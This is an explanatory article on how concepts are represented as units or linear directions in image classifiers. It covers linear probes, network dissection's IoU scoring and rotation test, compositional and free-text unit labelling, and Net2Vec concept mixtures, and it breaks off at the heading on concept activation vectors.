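# Linear directions for visual concepts in image networks: network dissection, concept activation vectors, and the comparison with language models

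## Units, directions and concepts inside an image network

An image network is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and usually computes a score for each class in a fixed list, such as zebra, fire engine or table lamp. It does this through a series of layers, each of which uses weights to turn the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. Training adjusts the weights to make the final scores correct, but nobody specifies what the activations in between should stand for. Since 2013 researchers have asked whether they nonetheless correspond to concepts, meaning properties people can name and label in images, such as a colour, a texture, a part, an object or a scene. "Lamp" might correspond to one activation in one layer, or a concept like "striped" might correspond to a fixed mixture of many activations, which geometrically is a direction. Such directions were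 already known from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. In these, the step from "man" to "king" also leads roughly from "woman" to "queen".

### From pixels to a stack of maps

Most of the early work on this question used convolutional networks. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights, say 3 pixels wide and 3 high with separate weights for red, green and blue. The layer places a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the 27 products. It then shifts the filter and repeats the calculation with the same weights until it has covered the image. A filter with positive weights on the left and negative ones on the right gives a large sum wherever a bright area borders a dark area to its right. The sums, arranged by position, form a map. An activation function is then applied to each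 number in the map. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

A layer with 256 filters produces a stack of 256 maps, and the filters of the next layer run over the whole stack. A unit is one channel of that stack, meaning one filter and the map it produces. Some papers call a unit a "filter" or "neuron", and in layers without image positions a unit is a single neuron. Towards the output, the maps usually get smaller and more numerous. For example, ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, turns a picture of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours into 1,024 maps of 14 × 14 numbers and finally into 2,048 maps of 7 × 7 (Alain and Bengio, 2016, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*).

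*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) pictures such a layer as a cube, with the image's width and height along two sides and the channels along the third. A slice through one channel is the map of one unit, which shows where in the image the unit is active. The values across all channels at one position form the activation vector at that position, which has 2,048 numbers in the last ResNet-50 layer. This vector holds everything the layer passes on about that part of the image.

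### One vector for the whole picture

Labels often apply to a whole picture, so the 49 activation vectors of a 7 × 7 layer must be combined into one. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, flatten the layer by joining its vectors end to end. A layer of width w, height h and c channels then gives a vector of w × h × c numbers, or 100,352 for the last ResNet-50 layer. Each number belongs to one unit at one position, so a direction in the flattened space can weight a unit heavily in the top left corner and ignore it in the bottom right, although people rarely mean "striped" to depend on where the stripes are.

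Averaging replaces each map with its mean, leaving one number per unit, or 2,048 in total. This discards location and weakens the signal from small objects. For example, a unit with the value 4.9 at one position and zero at the other 48 has an average of 0.1. Alain and Bengio averaged this way for ResNet-50. For Inception v3, another image classifier, whose first layers hold a few million activations each, they kept 1,000 activations chosen at random. They did this partly to save storage and partly because a classifier with too many inputs can fit almost any labels, even random ones, which makes its accuracy on the training pictures uninformative.

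*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches instead of sliding filters over it in each layer. A picture 224 pixels on a side gives, for instance, 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. A trained linear map turns each patch into a vector, which has 768 numbers in the Base model and keeps that length through all 12 layers. Each layer consists of attention, which mixes information across all patches, and a small two-layer network, the MLP, which works on each vector separately. Both add their result to the vector that came in, and the running total is called the residual stream.

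A patch's vector corresponds loosely to the activation vector at one position. The match is loose because attention can bring in information from anywhere in the image, starting at the first layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues prepend an extra vector, the class token, that belongs to no patch. Its state after the last layer represents the whole image, so there is usually no need to flatten or average.

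### Directions, axes and rotation

In a layer with just three units, the activation vector at one position is a point in three-dimensional space, and each unit is one coordinate axis. A direction is a vector of length 1. The dot product of an activation vector and a direction measures how far the activation vector extends along that direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates.

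Suppose that "red" is the direction (1, 0, 0), which is the axis of unit 1, and that "striped" is (0, 0.6, 0.8), between the axes of units 2 and 3. Some patches of pictures might then give these values:

| Patch | Activations (units 1, 2, 3) | Along "red" | Along "striped" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red door | (4, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Zebra flank | (0, 3, 4) | 0 | 5 |
| Red and white awning | (4, 3, 4) | 4 | 5 |
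| Tree trunk | (0, 5, 0) | 0 | 3 |

Unit 1 is enough to find red things, but finding stripes requires more than one unit. The tree trunk has a higher value on unit 2 than the zebra has, yet it lies less far along the striped direction. A cut-off at 4 on that direction separates the striped patches from the others.

Rotating the axes means describing the same points in a new set of perpendicular coordinates. For example, we can keep unit 1 and replace the other two with 0.6 × (unit 2) + 0.8 × (unit 3) and −0.8 × (unit 2) + 0.6 × (unit 3). The zebra flank moves from (0, 3, 4) to (0, 5, 0), and "striped" now has its own axis. A rotation that mixes units 1 and 2 would instead take "red" off its axis. Rotation preserves all lengths and angles between points, so a dot product can pick out the same concepts before and after. The network's output needn't change either. *Network Dissection* (Bau,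 Zhou and colleagues, 2017) points out that one can always build a second network whose later layers first undo the rotation and then carry on as the original did.

Even if the axes are otherwise that interchangeable, the activation function gives us a reason to expect concepts to lie on them. ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so its result depends on which coordinates it gets. Suppose two units have the sums 3 and −4 before ReLU, which turns them into 3 and 0. If we first rotate the pair, with the same 0.6 and 0.8 as above, the sums become −1.4 and −4.8, and ReLU turns both into 0. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes such a layer as having a "privileged basis", meaning that something in the architecture sets the axes apart and encourages concepts to line up with them during training. The paper adds that this encouragement may not be enough,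 and that concepts often don't line up with the axes.

Convolutional units have a privileged basis in this sense, as do the values inside a transformer's MLP. The residual stream does not, because no activation function acts on its coordinates one by one. This difference matters when applying methods from convolutional networks to vision transformers. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reports that transformers have special axes in their MLP and attention branches, which tests on the coordinates of the residual stream or the class token will miss. The distinction may be less sharp, however, since *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) finds a weak preference for the given axes even in the residual stream of language models. It suggests that a coordinate fed mainly by a few MLP units could share their tuning.

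### Linear probes

In a real layer, unlike in the toy example, researchers have to find the striped direction. The general tool is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a layer's activations while the network itself stays fixed. The researcher collects activation vectors from pictures with and without stripes. Training then looks for one weight per coordinate and a constant, such that the weighted sum plus the constant is positive for striped pictures and negative for the rest. In the toy example, the weights (0, 0.6, 0.8) and the constant −4 give the zebra flank a score of 1 and the tree trunk a score of −1. A probe's weights, scaled to length 1, are a direction, and concept activation vectors are directions obtained in this way.

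Alain and Bengio, who proposed probes for image networks, compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a system. They trained their probes to predict the network's own output classes rather than separate concepts, but noted that any other label could be used. On ResNet-50, which has 1,000 output classes, a probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first residual block and fell at almost every block after that, reaching 31% at the last.

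This fall comes from a change in the form of the information, because a layer can't add information about the picture that the layer before it didn't hold. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference by printing the raw bytes of an image file next to the picture of a lion that the file encodes. The bytes contain everything in the picture, but a person couldn't quickly recognize the lion from them. A probe measures how much of a property a weighted sum can recover, so the property may still be present in a more complex form when the score is low.

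A probe can score well on a layer that has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small network for handwritten digits while its weights were still random, and the probe error dropped from 8% at the input to 2% at a later layer. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) tested visual concepts in untrained copies of ResNet-50 and AlexNet, a convolutional classifier from 2012. A probe could read colour perfectly from both networks. On one set of images, it also got shape and texture right more than 60% of the time from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, where guessing would give 4.3%. So a probe accuracy of 60% for "striped" is weak evidence about the effect of training until someone has run the same probe on an untrained copy.

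*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of probing in language processing, describes a further check by Hewitt and Liang. They randomised the labels, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising, and subtracted its accuracy on the random labels from its accuracy on the real ones. The difference tended to be larger for linear probes than for more flexible ones, which is a good argument for keeping probes linear even where a more complex classifier would score higher.

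### What "a direction for stripes" can mean

The claim that a network has a direction for stripes can mean any of three things. The weakest is that stripes are readable, meaning that the dot product of the network's activations with some direction distinguishes striped pictures from others. A stronger claim is that the network uses the direction, so that its output would change if the activations moved along it. Some authors mean that the direction coincides with a single unit, so that channel 87, for example, could be called the stripe detector.

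A probe alone shows only that a concept can be read from a layer's activations, not that the network uses it. The researcher trains the probe after the network is finished, and the network's output plays no part in that training. In the toy layer, a probe reads stripes without error from the two units that carry them, units 2 and 3. Suppose a later layer computes a class score as 4 × (unit 2) − 3 × (unit 3). The score depends on both units, but a step of length 1 along the striped direction changes it by 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8, which is zero.

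A concept that a linear probe reads more accurately doesn't necessarily have more influence on a network's output. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, tend to favour texture when an object's shape and texture conflict. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) trained linear probes on the frozen layers of two such classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, the probes were more accurate for shape (77.9%) than for texture (65.6%). In ResNet-50, just before the final averaging, they were more accurate for texture (80.9%) than for shape (66.2%). Favouring texture doesn't mean that a network ignores shape, so AlexNet isn't a clean case of a readable property that goes unused.

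In a cleaner case from language, Belinkov reports that he, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data in which some property had the same value in every example, so it was useless for the task. They found that probes could still learn to predict it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, makes the same point about "leftover" information from earlier processing, which later layers may never access.

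Evidence that a network uses a direction has to involve the rest of the network. Kim and colleagues calculate how fast a class score changes as the activations move a tiny step along a concept's direction. Other researchers make larger changes, either removing a unit or direction and counting the resulting errors (ablation) or adding a multiple of the direction and observing the output (steering). These experiments show that the direction affects the output, but not that "stripes" is the right name for it, since a step along (0, 0.6, 0.8) also shifts whatever else units 2 and 3 represent.

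Testing the single-unit claim requires comparing the network's own axes with other directions. Finding a unit whose map matches the labelled stripes in many pictures shows that stripes can be read from the layer. But if nearly every direction in the layer matched some concept equally well, the match would not be evidence that units are special. Bau and colleagues made this comparison using network dissection, their method for matching units to labelled images. They rotated the axes of an AlexNet layer at random and found that single coordinates matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than before. Even a perfect match doesn't show whether the network uses the concept. In the toy layer, "red" lies exactly on unit 1, but the score 4 × (unit 2) − 3 × (unit 3) doesn't depend on that unit.

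## Matching single units to labelled images: network dissection

Two early papers disagreed about whether single units are especially interpretable. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found single units no easier to interpret than random mixtures of units. A year later, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, found units that detected lamps, buildings and people in a network trained only to classify scenes. Both groups had people look at the images that activated a unit most and say what they had in common. Network dissection replaced this judgement with a score computed from labelled pixels, so researchers could compare the number of concepts matched by single units with the number matched by random directions.

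### What the strongest images seemed to show

Szegedy and colleagues took pictures that the network hadn't trained on and listed the ones with the highest activation for a given unit, which are those whose activation vectors have the largest dot products with that unit's axis. They then made the same kind of list using a random direction instead of the axis. In a network for handwritten digits, the top pictures for one unit were digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction were twos with a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top photographs also seemed to share a visible feature whether they were listed by unit or by random direction. They concluded that the units are no better than a random set of axes for inspecting what a layer represents.

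This evidence is weak because each list held only a handful of pictures, and people can find something in common among almost any handful. Szegedy and colleagues gave no score that could have ranked random directions below units. They also warned that such lists give little information about how a layer behaves on other inputs.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues trained a network with AlexNet's architecture on 2.4 million pictures of 205 kinds of scene from the Places collection. They first removed segments of a picture for as long as the network still recognised the scene. In bedrooms, the bed remained in 87% of cases, so objects mattered for recognising scenes. To find which part of a picture a unit responds to, they covered small patches one at a time and recorded how the unit's activation changed. In the last convolutional layer, after pooling (a step that shrinks the activation maps), the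 regions that units responded to were about 72 pixels wide on average, although the architecture would allow 195.

Crowd workers then saw the 60 pictures that activated each unit most strongly, masked to show only the region that activated it. They named the common theme and marked the pictures that didn't fit. For around 60% of the units in each layer, more than three quarters of the pictures fitted the theme. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 15 detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps, each of a different type. Another 115 detected no object. The number of units per object correlated at 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which that object is the best identifier, but only at 0.54 with how often the object appears in pictures. The detectors therefore seem to reflect which objects are useful for the network's task.

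These results contradict those of Szegedy and colleagues less directly than they seem to, because Zhou, Khosla and colleagues never showed the workers pictures chosen using a random direction. Even if single units detect lamps, random mixtures of units might detect them just as well.

### How network dissection scores a unit

Bau and colleagues treated each unit as a program for outlining one concept in pictures, and measured how good the outlines were. This requires pictures in which someone has already outlined the concepts. They merged five existing collections into one called Broden, short for "broadly and densely labelled". It has 468 scene labels, 584 objects, 234 parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. These counts add up to 1,376, but the paper gives a total of 1,197 concepts and doesn't explain the difference. Objects, parts and materials mostly have pixel-level outlines.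 A scene or texture label covers the whole picture, and software assigned one of the eleven colour names to every pixel. One pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

The scoring then goes as follows:

1. Run every Broden picture through the network and record the unit's map for each.
2. Pool all the values in these maps and find the threshold that only the top 0.5% exceed. Each unit gets its own threshold.
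3. Enlarge each map to the size of the picture's label mask, filling in the values between the original points by interpolation.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. This is the unit's mask.
5. Compare the unit's mask with the mask of every concept, using intersection over union (IoU).

For a unit mask M and a concept mask L, the score is

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

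where the bars count pixels and the sums run over pictures. Only pictures with at least one label from the concept's category enter the sums, since a picture that nobody labelled for textures can't count against a texture.

Suppose we score a unit for "lamp" on three pictures. In the first, the lamp covers 100 pixels and the unit's mask covers 60, of which 40 are on the lamp. In the second, the lamp covers 50 pixels, but the unit stays below its threshold. The third has no lamp, and the unit's mask covers 20 pixels of something else. The intersection is 40 pixels. The union is 120 in the first picture (100 + 60 − 40), 50 in the second and 20 in the third, or 190 in all. The IoU is therefore 40/190, or about 0.21. The missed lamp and the false alarm both lower it by enlarging the union.

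Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit gets the label with the highest score. A layer's summary figure is its number of unique detectors, which counts each concept that labels at least one unit, so six lamp units count once.

A cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If the unit's mask and the concept's mask are equally large, they need to share only about 8% of their pixels to reach it. The best detectors score far higher, and some units for buses and aeroplanes exceed 0.25. But 0.04 is well above chance for any one label. If a mask covers 0.5% of the pixels without regard to the concept, we expect it to cover 0.5% of the concept too, so its expected IoU is at most 0.005. However, each unit is given the highest-scoring of more than a thousand labels, which makes a chance match more likely. Bau and colleagues report that other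 cut-offs change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks the same.

### The ceiling that the threshold sets

The 0.5% threshold also limits how well a unit can score on a common concept. Suppose the unit's mask covers a fraction 0.005 of the scored pixels and the concept covers a larger fraction q. The intersection can't be larger than the mask, and the union can't be smaller than the concept, so the IoU can't exceed 0.005/q, even if every pixel the unit marks is correct. The unit can therefore reach the 0.04 cutoff for detectors only if the concept covers at most 12.5% of the pixels. For a concept that covers 20%, the maximum IoU is 0.025, so no unit can count as its detector.

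Colours are the clearest case, since each pixel has exactly one of eleven colour names. A colour covers 9% of the pixels on average, and a colour with that coverage has a ceiling of 0.055, barely above the cut-off. A colour that covers more than an eighth of the pixels can't have a detector, however closely a unit's activation tracks it.

The ceiling can be higher for other categories, because Bau and colleagues set the threshold over the whole data set but compute the IoU only on pictures with labels from the concept's category. If a unit fires only in a tenth of the pictures, it fires on 5% of their pixels, and its ceiling on those pictures is 0.05/q.

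*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the paper, varied the threshold from the top 0.25% to the top 4%. At looser settings, more units got general labels such as colours and textures. For example, at 0.5% one unit was labelled for paintings and another for horses, but at looser settings "brown" was the best label for both. The ceiling probably explains part of this, because at 4% it no longer rules out any concept. The extended paper justifies the tight threshold on the grounds that it reveals the specific concept a unit responds to. That is reasonable, but the labels then describe only a unit's strongest responses and leave out weaker ones, such as the horse unit's response to brown things.

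### Whether people accept the labels

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed crowd workers a word or phrase and 15 pictures marked with the regions that most activated a unit, and asked whether the phrase described most of those regions. Some phrases came from network dissection and others from people who had described the same units. The workers weren't told which were which. The test covered only units that people had been able to describe.

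| AlexNet layer | Units people could describe | Human descriptions accepted | Network dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

In the fifth and last convolutional layer, conv5, workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. The automatic labels covered 194 of the layer's 256 units, so workers accepted them for roughly 138 units. Zhou, Bau and colleagues show that the gap depends on the type of concept. For scene units in conv5, workers accepted the automatic labels slightly more often than the human ones (86% against 81%), but for texture units they accepted 39% of the automatic labels and 96% of the human ones. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in conv1 to Broden's vocabulary,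 which has too few words for the simple patterns found there.

The workers saw only the 15 pictures that each unit responded to most strongly, so these percentages measure whether a label fits those pictures, not how often the unit also fires on something else.

### Which networks have more detectors

An automatic score let Bau and colleagues compare networks with thousands of units. In AlexNet, colours and textures dominate the first two layers, and most object and part detectors appear in conv5. They compared the last convolutional layers of several classifiers and found the largest number of unique detectors in ResNet, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The extended paper adds DenseNet, which ranks second. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more detectors than networks trained to recognise the objects in ImageNet, presumably because recognising a kitchen or a street involves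 recognising many objects.

The ranking of architectures needs some caution, since a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. Zhou, Bau and colleagues list this among the biases of their method. When they divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG ranked first. They also widened conv5 of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units, after replacing the layers above it with a simple average. Accuracy changed by no more than about half a percentage point, but the number of unique detectors rose clearly. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few concepts.

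The training task also affects which detectors a network develops. In self-supervised training, a network learns without human labels from a task built from the data itself, such as putting shuffled image pieces in order or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. Networks trained this way had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One trained to colour in black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input had no colour. But a network trained to write captions had many object detectors, even though it learned from sentences rather than object labels.

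AlexNet trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training, had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations to a standard average and spread. It raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training, so that concepts no longer line up with single units. They offer this as an intuition and didn't test it separately.

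Starting from different random weights made little difference to the number of detectors. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps, and the layer as a whole didn't go through a stage of texture detectors first. Individual units did change concepts during training, though, and one matched roads before it matched cars. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues trained an ImageNet network further on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in conv5 kept their concept. Others switched to a concept that looked similar. For example, a unit for white dogs became a waterfall detector.

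### The rotation test

These counts don't settle the dispute with Szegedy and colleagues, because random directions might match just as many concepts. Bau and colleagues tested this on conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places. They applied the same random rotation to every 256-dimensional activation vector, which made each new coordinate a random mixture of all the units. They then ran network dissection on these coordinates as if they were units, with new thresholds but the same pictures, labels and cut-off.

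The number of unique detectors was 80% lower on the rotated axes. Smaller rotations removed fewer detectors. Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one for scenes and one for objects. The number fell in both, and by more in the scene network, which started with more detectors.

Later layers can undo a rotation, and Zhou, Bau and colleagues tested whether a network can also learn from the rotated activations directly. They froze the convolutional layers of a scene network with 50.3% accuracy and trained new upper layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with the rotated ones. The rotated layer was therefore about as useful for classification, although far fewer of its coordinates matched a nameable concept.

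Their examples also suggest why Szegedy and colleagues came to a different conclusion. For some random mixtures, such as one that matched heads, the strongest pictures looked highly consistent, but the IoU over the whole data set was lower than for the best single unit. This is probably because a mixture's few highest values can come from one unit that happens to have a large weight, while the rest of the top 0.5% comes from other units with other concepts, so a person who looks at only ten pictures sees just the consistent ones.

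The test gives good evidence that single units match labelled concepts better than random directions do, as one would expect if ReLU tends to make concepts line up with the axes.

The large drop that Bau and colleagues measured after rotating the axes doesn't show that concepts lie only on single units, because a similar drop could occur if most concepts lay on mixtures of units. In a space of 256 dimensions, the cosine between a concept's direction and a random axis is typically about 1/16, where 1 would be perfect alignment. Even the closest of 256 rotated axes usually reaches only about 0.2. Suppose that a layer has 50 concepts on single units and another 500 on mixtures. Dissecting the original axes would find the 50, and dissecting random axes would find very few of the 550, so the count would drop sharply.

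Comparing units with random mixtures of units doesn't show that a unit is the best direction for its concept, because a well-chosen mixture might do better. For example, if a scene network has 15 units that each respond to a different kind of building, a weighted sum of them might track buildings in general better than any one of them. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a concept often corresponds to a combination of several units, which their method can't find. Net2Vec, a later method, learns such combinations from the same kind of labelled pixels. Researchers test separately whether the network uses a labelled unit, by removing it.

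### More than one concept per unit

A single word is often a poor description of a unit, so Mu and Andreas (2020) used logical formulas as labels in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They kept the threshold and the IoU from network dissection and changed only the set of possible labels. There are too many formulas to try them all, so they used beam search. The search starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each with AND, OR or NOT and one more concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this up to a length of ten concepts.

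Across the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet trained on scenes, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. One unit that network dissection labels "bullring" responds to sports fields in general. Its formula includes bullrings, pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and others, but excludes football fields. The unit's IoU rose from 0.05 for "bullring" to 0.17 for the full formula. The "bullring" label is therefore misleadingly narrow, even though it passes the 0.04 cut-off.

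Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 88 of them (69%) had learned a meaningful combination. The other 31% were polysemantic, responding to at least some unrelated concepts. Of the 88, 50 had formulas whose words are clearly related in meaning, such as different kinds of tower. Another 28 had formulas whose words are unrelated in meaning but name things that look alike. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a unit that responds to vertical rails, which Broden has no label for. The last 10 responded to a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as water that isn't blue.

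Some of the rise in IoU comes from the method itself. The search can always return the single concept, so allowing longer formulas can't lower the best score, and a formula with enough ORs can cover many accidental matches. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, note that longer formulas can inflate IoU artificially. Running the same search on randomly rotated axes would show how much of the gain is specific to units. Beam search may also miss the best formula, because it drops every partial formula outside the top ten. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaces it with a search that is certain to find the formula with the highest IoU, though that formula may still fit by accident.

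### Weaker activations

La Rosa and colleagues object mainly to using only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. This could make a layer seem uninterpretable when its units follow clear concepts at lower activations, or interpretable when they don't. In preliminary experiments, they found that the network uses several ranges of activation in its decisions, and that labels change with the threshold. Their method groups a unit's non-zero activations into clusters by strength and searches for a formula for each cluster, giving the unit one label per range.

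They also recommend reporting other measures alongside IoU. Two of these divide the intersection by the area of either the unit's masks or the concept's masks, instead of by their union. In the lamp example, 40 of the 80 pixels in the unit's masks were on lamps, so half of the unit's activity was on the concept. The lamps covered 150 pixels, so the unit's masks covered 27% of the lamp area. Reporting these measures separately avoids the ceiling that IoU has for common concepts. If a unit fires only on a colour that covers 20% of all pixels, its IoU can't exceed 0.025, even though 100% of its activity is on the concept.

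### Labels that nobody listed in advance

Unit 106 was labelled "bullring" partly because Broden has no label for sports fields in general, and network dissection can only assign labels that are in its dataset. A 2020 version of the method replaces human annotators' masks with masks from a segmentation model, a network that outlines objects, but it is still limited to the concepts that model learned.

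In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues replaced the fixed list of concepts with free-form descriptions. For each of about 20,000 units in seven networks, they collected the 15 pictures that activated the unit most, marked the active regions, and asked three people to describe what the regions had in common. Their method, MILAN, trains a captioning model on these descriptions and uses it to describe units in other networks. Among the likely captions, it favours those that would be unlikely for other units, because a phrase such as "similar colours" fits too many units.

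On networks not used in its training, MILAN's descriptions were closer to human descriptions than network dissection's labels were. For an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, MILAN scored 0.38 on a measure of text similarity, network dissection scored 0.24, and compositional explanations scored 0.01. The comparison favours MILAN because it learned from descriptions written in the same style as the reference answers, while network dissection outputs single words and compositional explanations output formulas. MILAN also makes mistakes that a fixed list of labels would prevent, such as describing a unit that responds to yellow and green animals, food and instruments as "noodle dishes".

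Free descriptions are useful when nobody knows in advance what to look for. Hernandez and colleagues searched MILAN's output for words like "face" and "nose" in networks trained on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces. They found 142 units that respond to human faces, compared with 213 in networks trained on the unblurred images.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels units without collecting descriptions. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, to score how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each picture in an unlabelled collection. The method then averages a unit's activation map over each picture and finds the word whose scores best match these averages, giving most weight to the pictures that activate the unit most.

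Most units have no known correct label to compare with, but each unit in the output layer stands for a named class. Oikarinen and Weng compared the methods on 267 output units of a scene network whose class names appear in Broden. CLIP-Dissect gave the exact name for 58% of them and network dissection for 44%, even though network dissection had the labelled masks. CLIP-Dissect was also right for 95% of the output units of a ResNet-50 when choosing among the 1,000 ImageNet class names. Output units are easy cases because training forces each one to represent a single nameable class. For 500 randomly chosen units, raters found CLIP-Dissect's label a good match 65.5% of the time on average.

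CLIP-Dissect gains this flexibility but loses information about location. It reduces each map to one number, so it can't distinguish a unit that fires on lamps from one that fires on the bedrooms around them. Oikarinen and Weng name this as their main limitation and note that the method sometimes gives a unit a label that is too abstract. Network dissection can distinguish the two units if the lamps are outlined in its labelled images.

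### Units in vision transformers

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating such labels, notes that compositional explanations need segmentation masks and apply mainly to convolutional units. One could arrange a transformer unit's values by patch into a 14 × 14 map, much like a convolutional unit's, but attention mixes information across patches, so where the unit is active is a less reliable guide to what it responds to.

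Methods that produce free text have fewer problems with transformers. Hernandez and colleagues included 1,200 units from a DINO vision transformer, 100 from each of its 12 layers, all taken from the MLPs, which have a privileged basis. MILAN, trained only on convolutional networks, described these units about as well as convolutional units from an unfamiliar architecture, with a similarity score of 0.34 compared with 0.28 to 0.35. Oikarinen and Weng also applied CLIP-Dissect to a vision transformer, but judged the labels only by looking at examples. A good description of an MLP unit does not show whether a random direction in the same layer would have received an equally good one. The rotation test measured this for AlexNet.

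## Learning a concept's direction from examples

If a network represents a concept with a mixture of units rather than a single unit, researchers usually learn the mixture's weights from labelled pictures. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) did this for the concepts in Broden and compared each learned mixture with the best single unit for the same concept.

### Mixtures against the best single unit

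Fong and Vedaldi worked mainly with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and they learned weights for two tasks. The first was to outline a concept, which they could test on the 682 concepts with pixel labels. They kept network dissection's threshold, so at each position a unit contributes 1 if its activation is in its own top 0.5% and 0 otherwise. The learned weights combine these votes into a mask:

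M(x) = σ( Σₖ wₖ · [Aₖ(x) > Tₖ] )

Here Aₖ(x) is the map of unit k for picture x, Tₖ is the unit's threshold, and the square bracket equals 1 where the inequality holds. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the mask includes every position where the result exceeds ½. If one weight is 1 and all the others are 0, the formula describes a single unit.

The second task was to decide whether a concept appears anywhere in a picture. Fong and Vedaldi averaged each unit's map without a threshold and learned one weight per unit plus a constant. This is an ordinary linear probe, and its weights are a direction in the space of averaged activations. The weights from the first task aren't quite a direction in activation space, because they apply to votes, and two patches with very different activations can produce the same votes.

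A mixture has an unfair advantage on the pictures it learned from, since every single unit is also a possible mixture. Fong and Vedaldi therefore chose both the weights and the best unit on training pictures and scored them on others. On average the mixtures did better in both tasks. This is the share of concepts for which the mixture at least equalled the best unit:

| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
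|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the concept | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Detecting it in the picture | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

Most of the exceptions, where a single unit did better than the mixture, look like failures of training. In conv5, there were 133 such concepts in the detection task, and 103 of them had at most 20 training pictures. In the outlining task, the exceptions were concepts that either had few examples or covered less than 1% of the picture. There is little evidence of a group of concepts that single units truly describe better.

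Even for colours, which are simple concepts, some mixtures scored up to four times as high as the best single unit. Part of this gain probably comes from the 0.5% threshold. It makes a single unit's mask too small to cover a common colour, while 128 units together can cover up to 64% of all positions. The detection task doesn't use a threshold, so the threshold can't explain the gains there.

Mixtures helped even more in networks trained without human labels, where scores for outlining concepts rose five- or sixfold, compared with two- to fourfold in networks trained on labelled classes. Fong and Vedaldi take this to mean that self-supervised networks spread these concepts over more units. That would also explain why Bau and colleagues found so few object detectors in such networks.

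### How many units a concept needs

To count the units that matter, Fong and Vedaldi ranked the conv5 units by the size of their weights, kept only the top-ranked ones and trained again. For outlining, performance peaked at 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For detection, scenes needed about 15 units and most other categories levelled off by 50, with materials among the slowest. These numbers depend partly on the training procedure, because adding units beyond the peak made the outlines of materials and parts worse, even though extra units can't remove information.

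Concepts also share units. Unit 66 in conv5, for example, responds to the torsos of farm animals and so helps to outline sheep, horses and cows. Some sharing is unavoidable when a layer has fewer units than there are concepts. If the concepts were spread evenly, each conv1 unit would be the best choice for 10.7 of them in the outlining task, but about 15% of the units were the best choice for at least 20. In most layers, a substantial share of units was never the best choice for any concept.

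The mixtures are still related to the single units that network dissection finds. For 82% of concepts in conv5, units with a higher IoU for the concept tended to have a larger positive weight in its mixture.

Fong and Vedaldi also compared the learned directions with one another, as people do with word vectors. The nearest neighbours of "dog" were "cat", with a cosine of 0.81, and "horse", with 0.73. The learned direction closest to "grass" minus "green" plus "blue" was "sky", but the cosine was only 0.17.

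### Concept activation vectors

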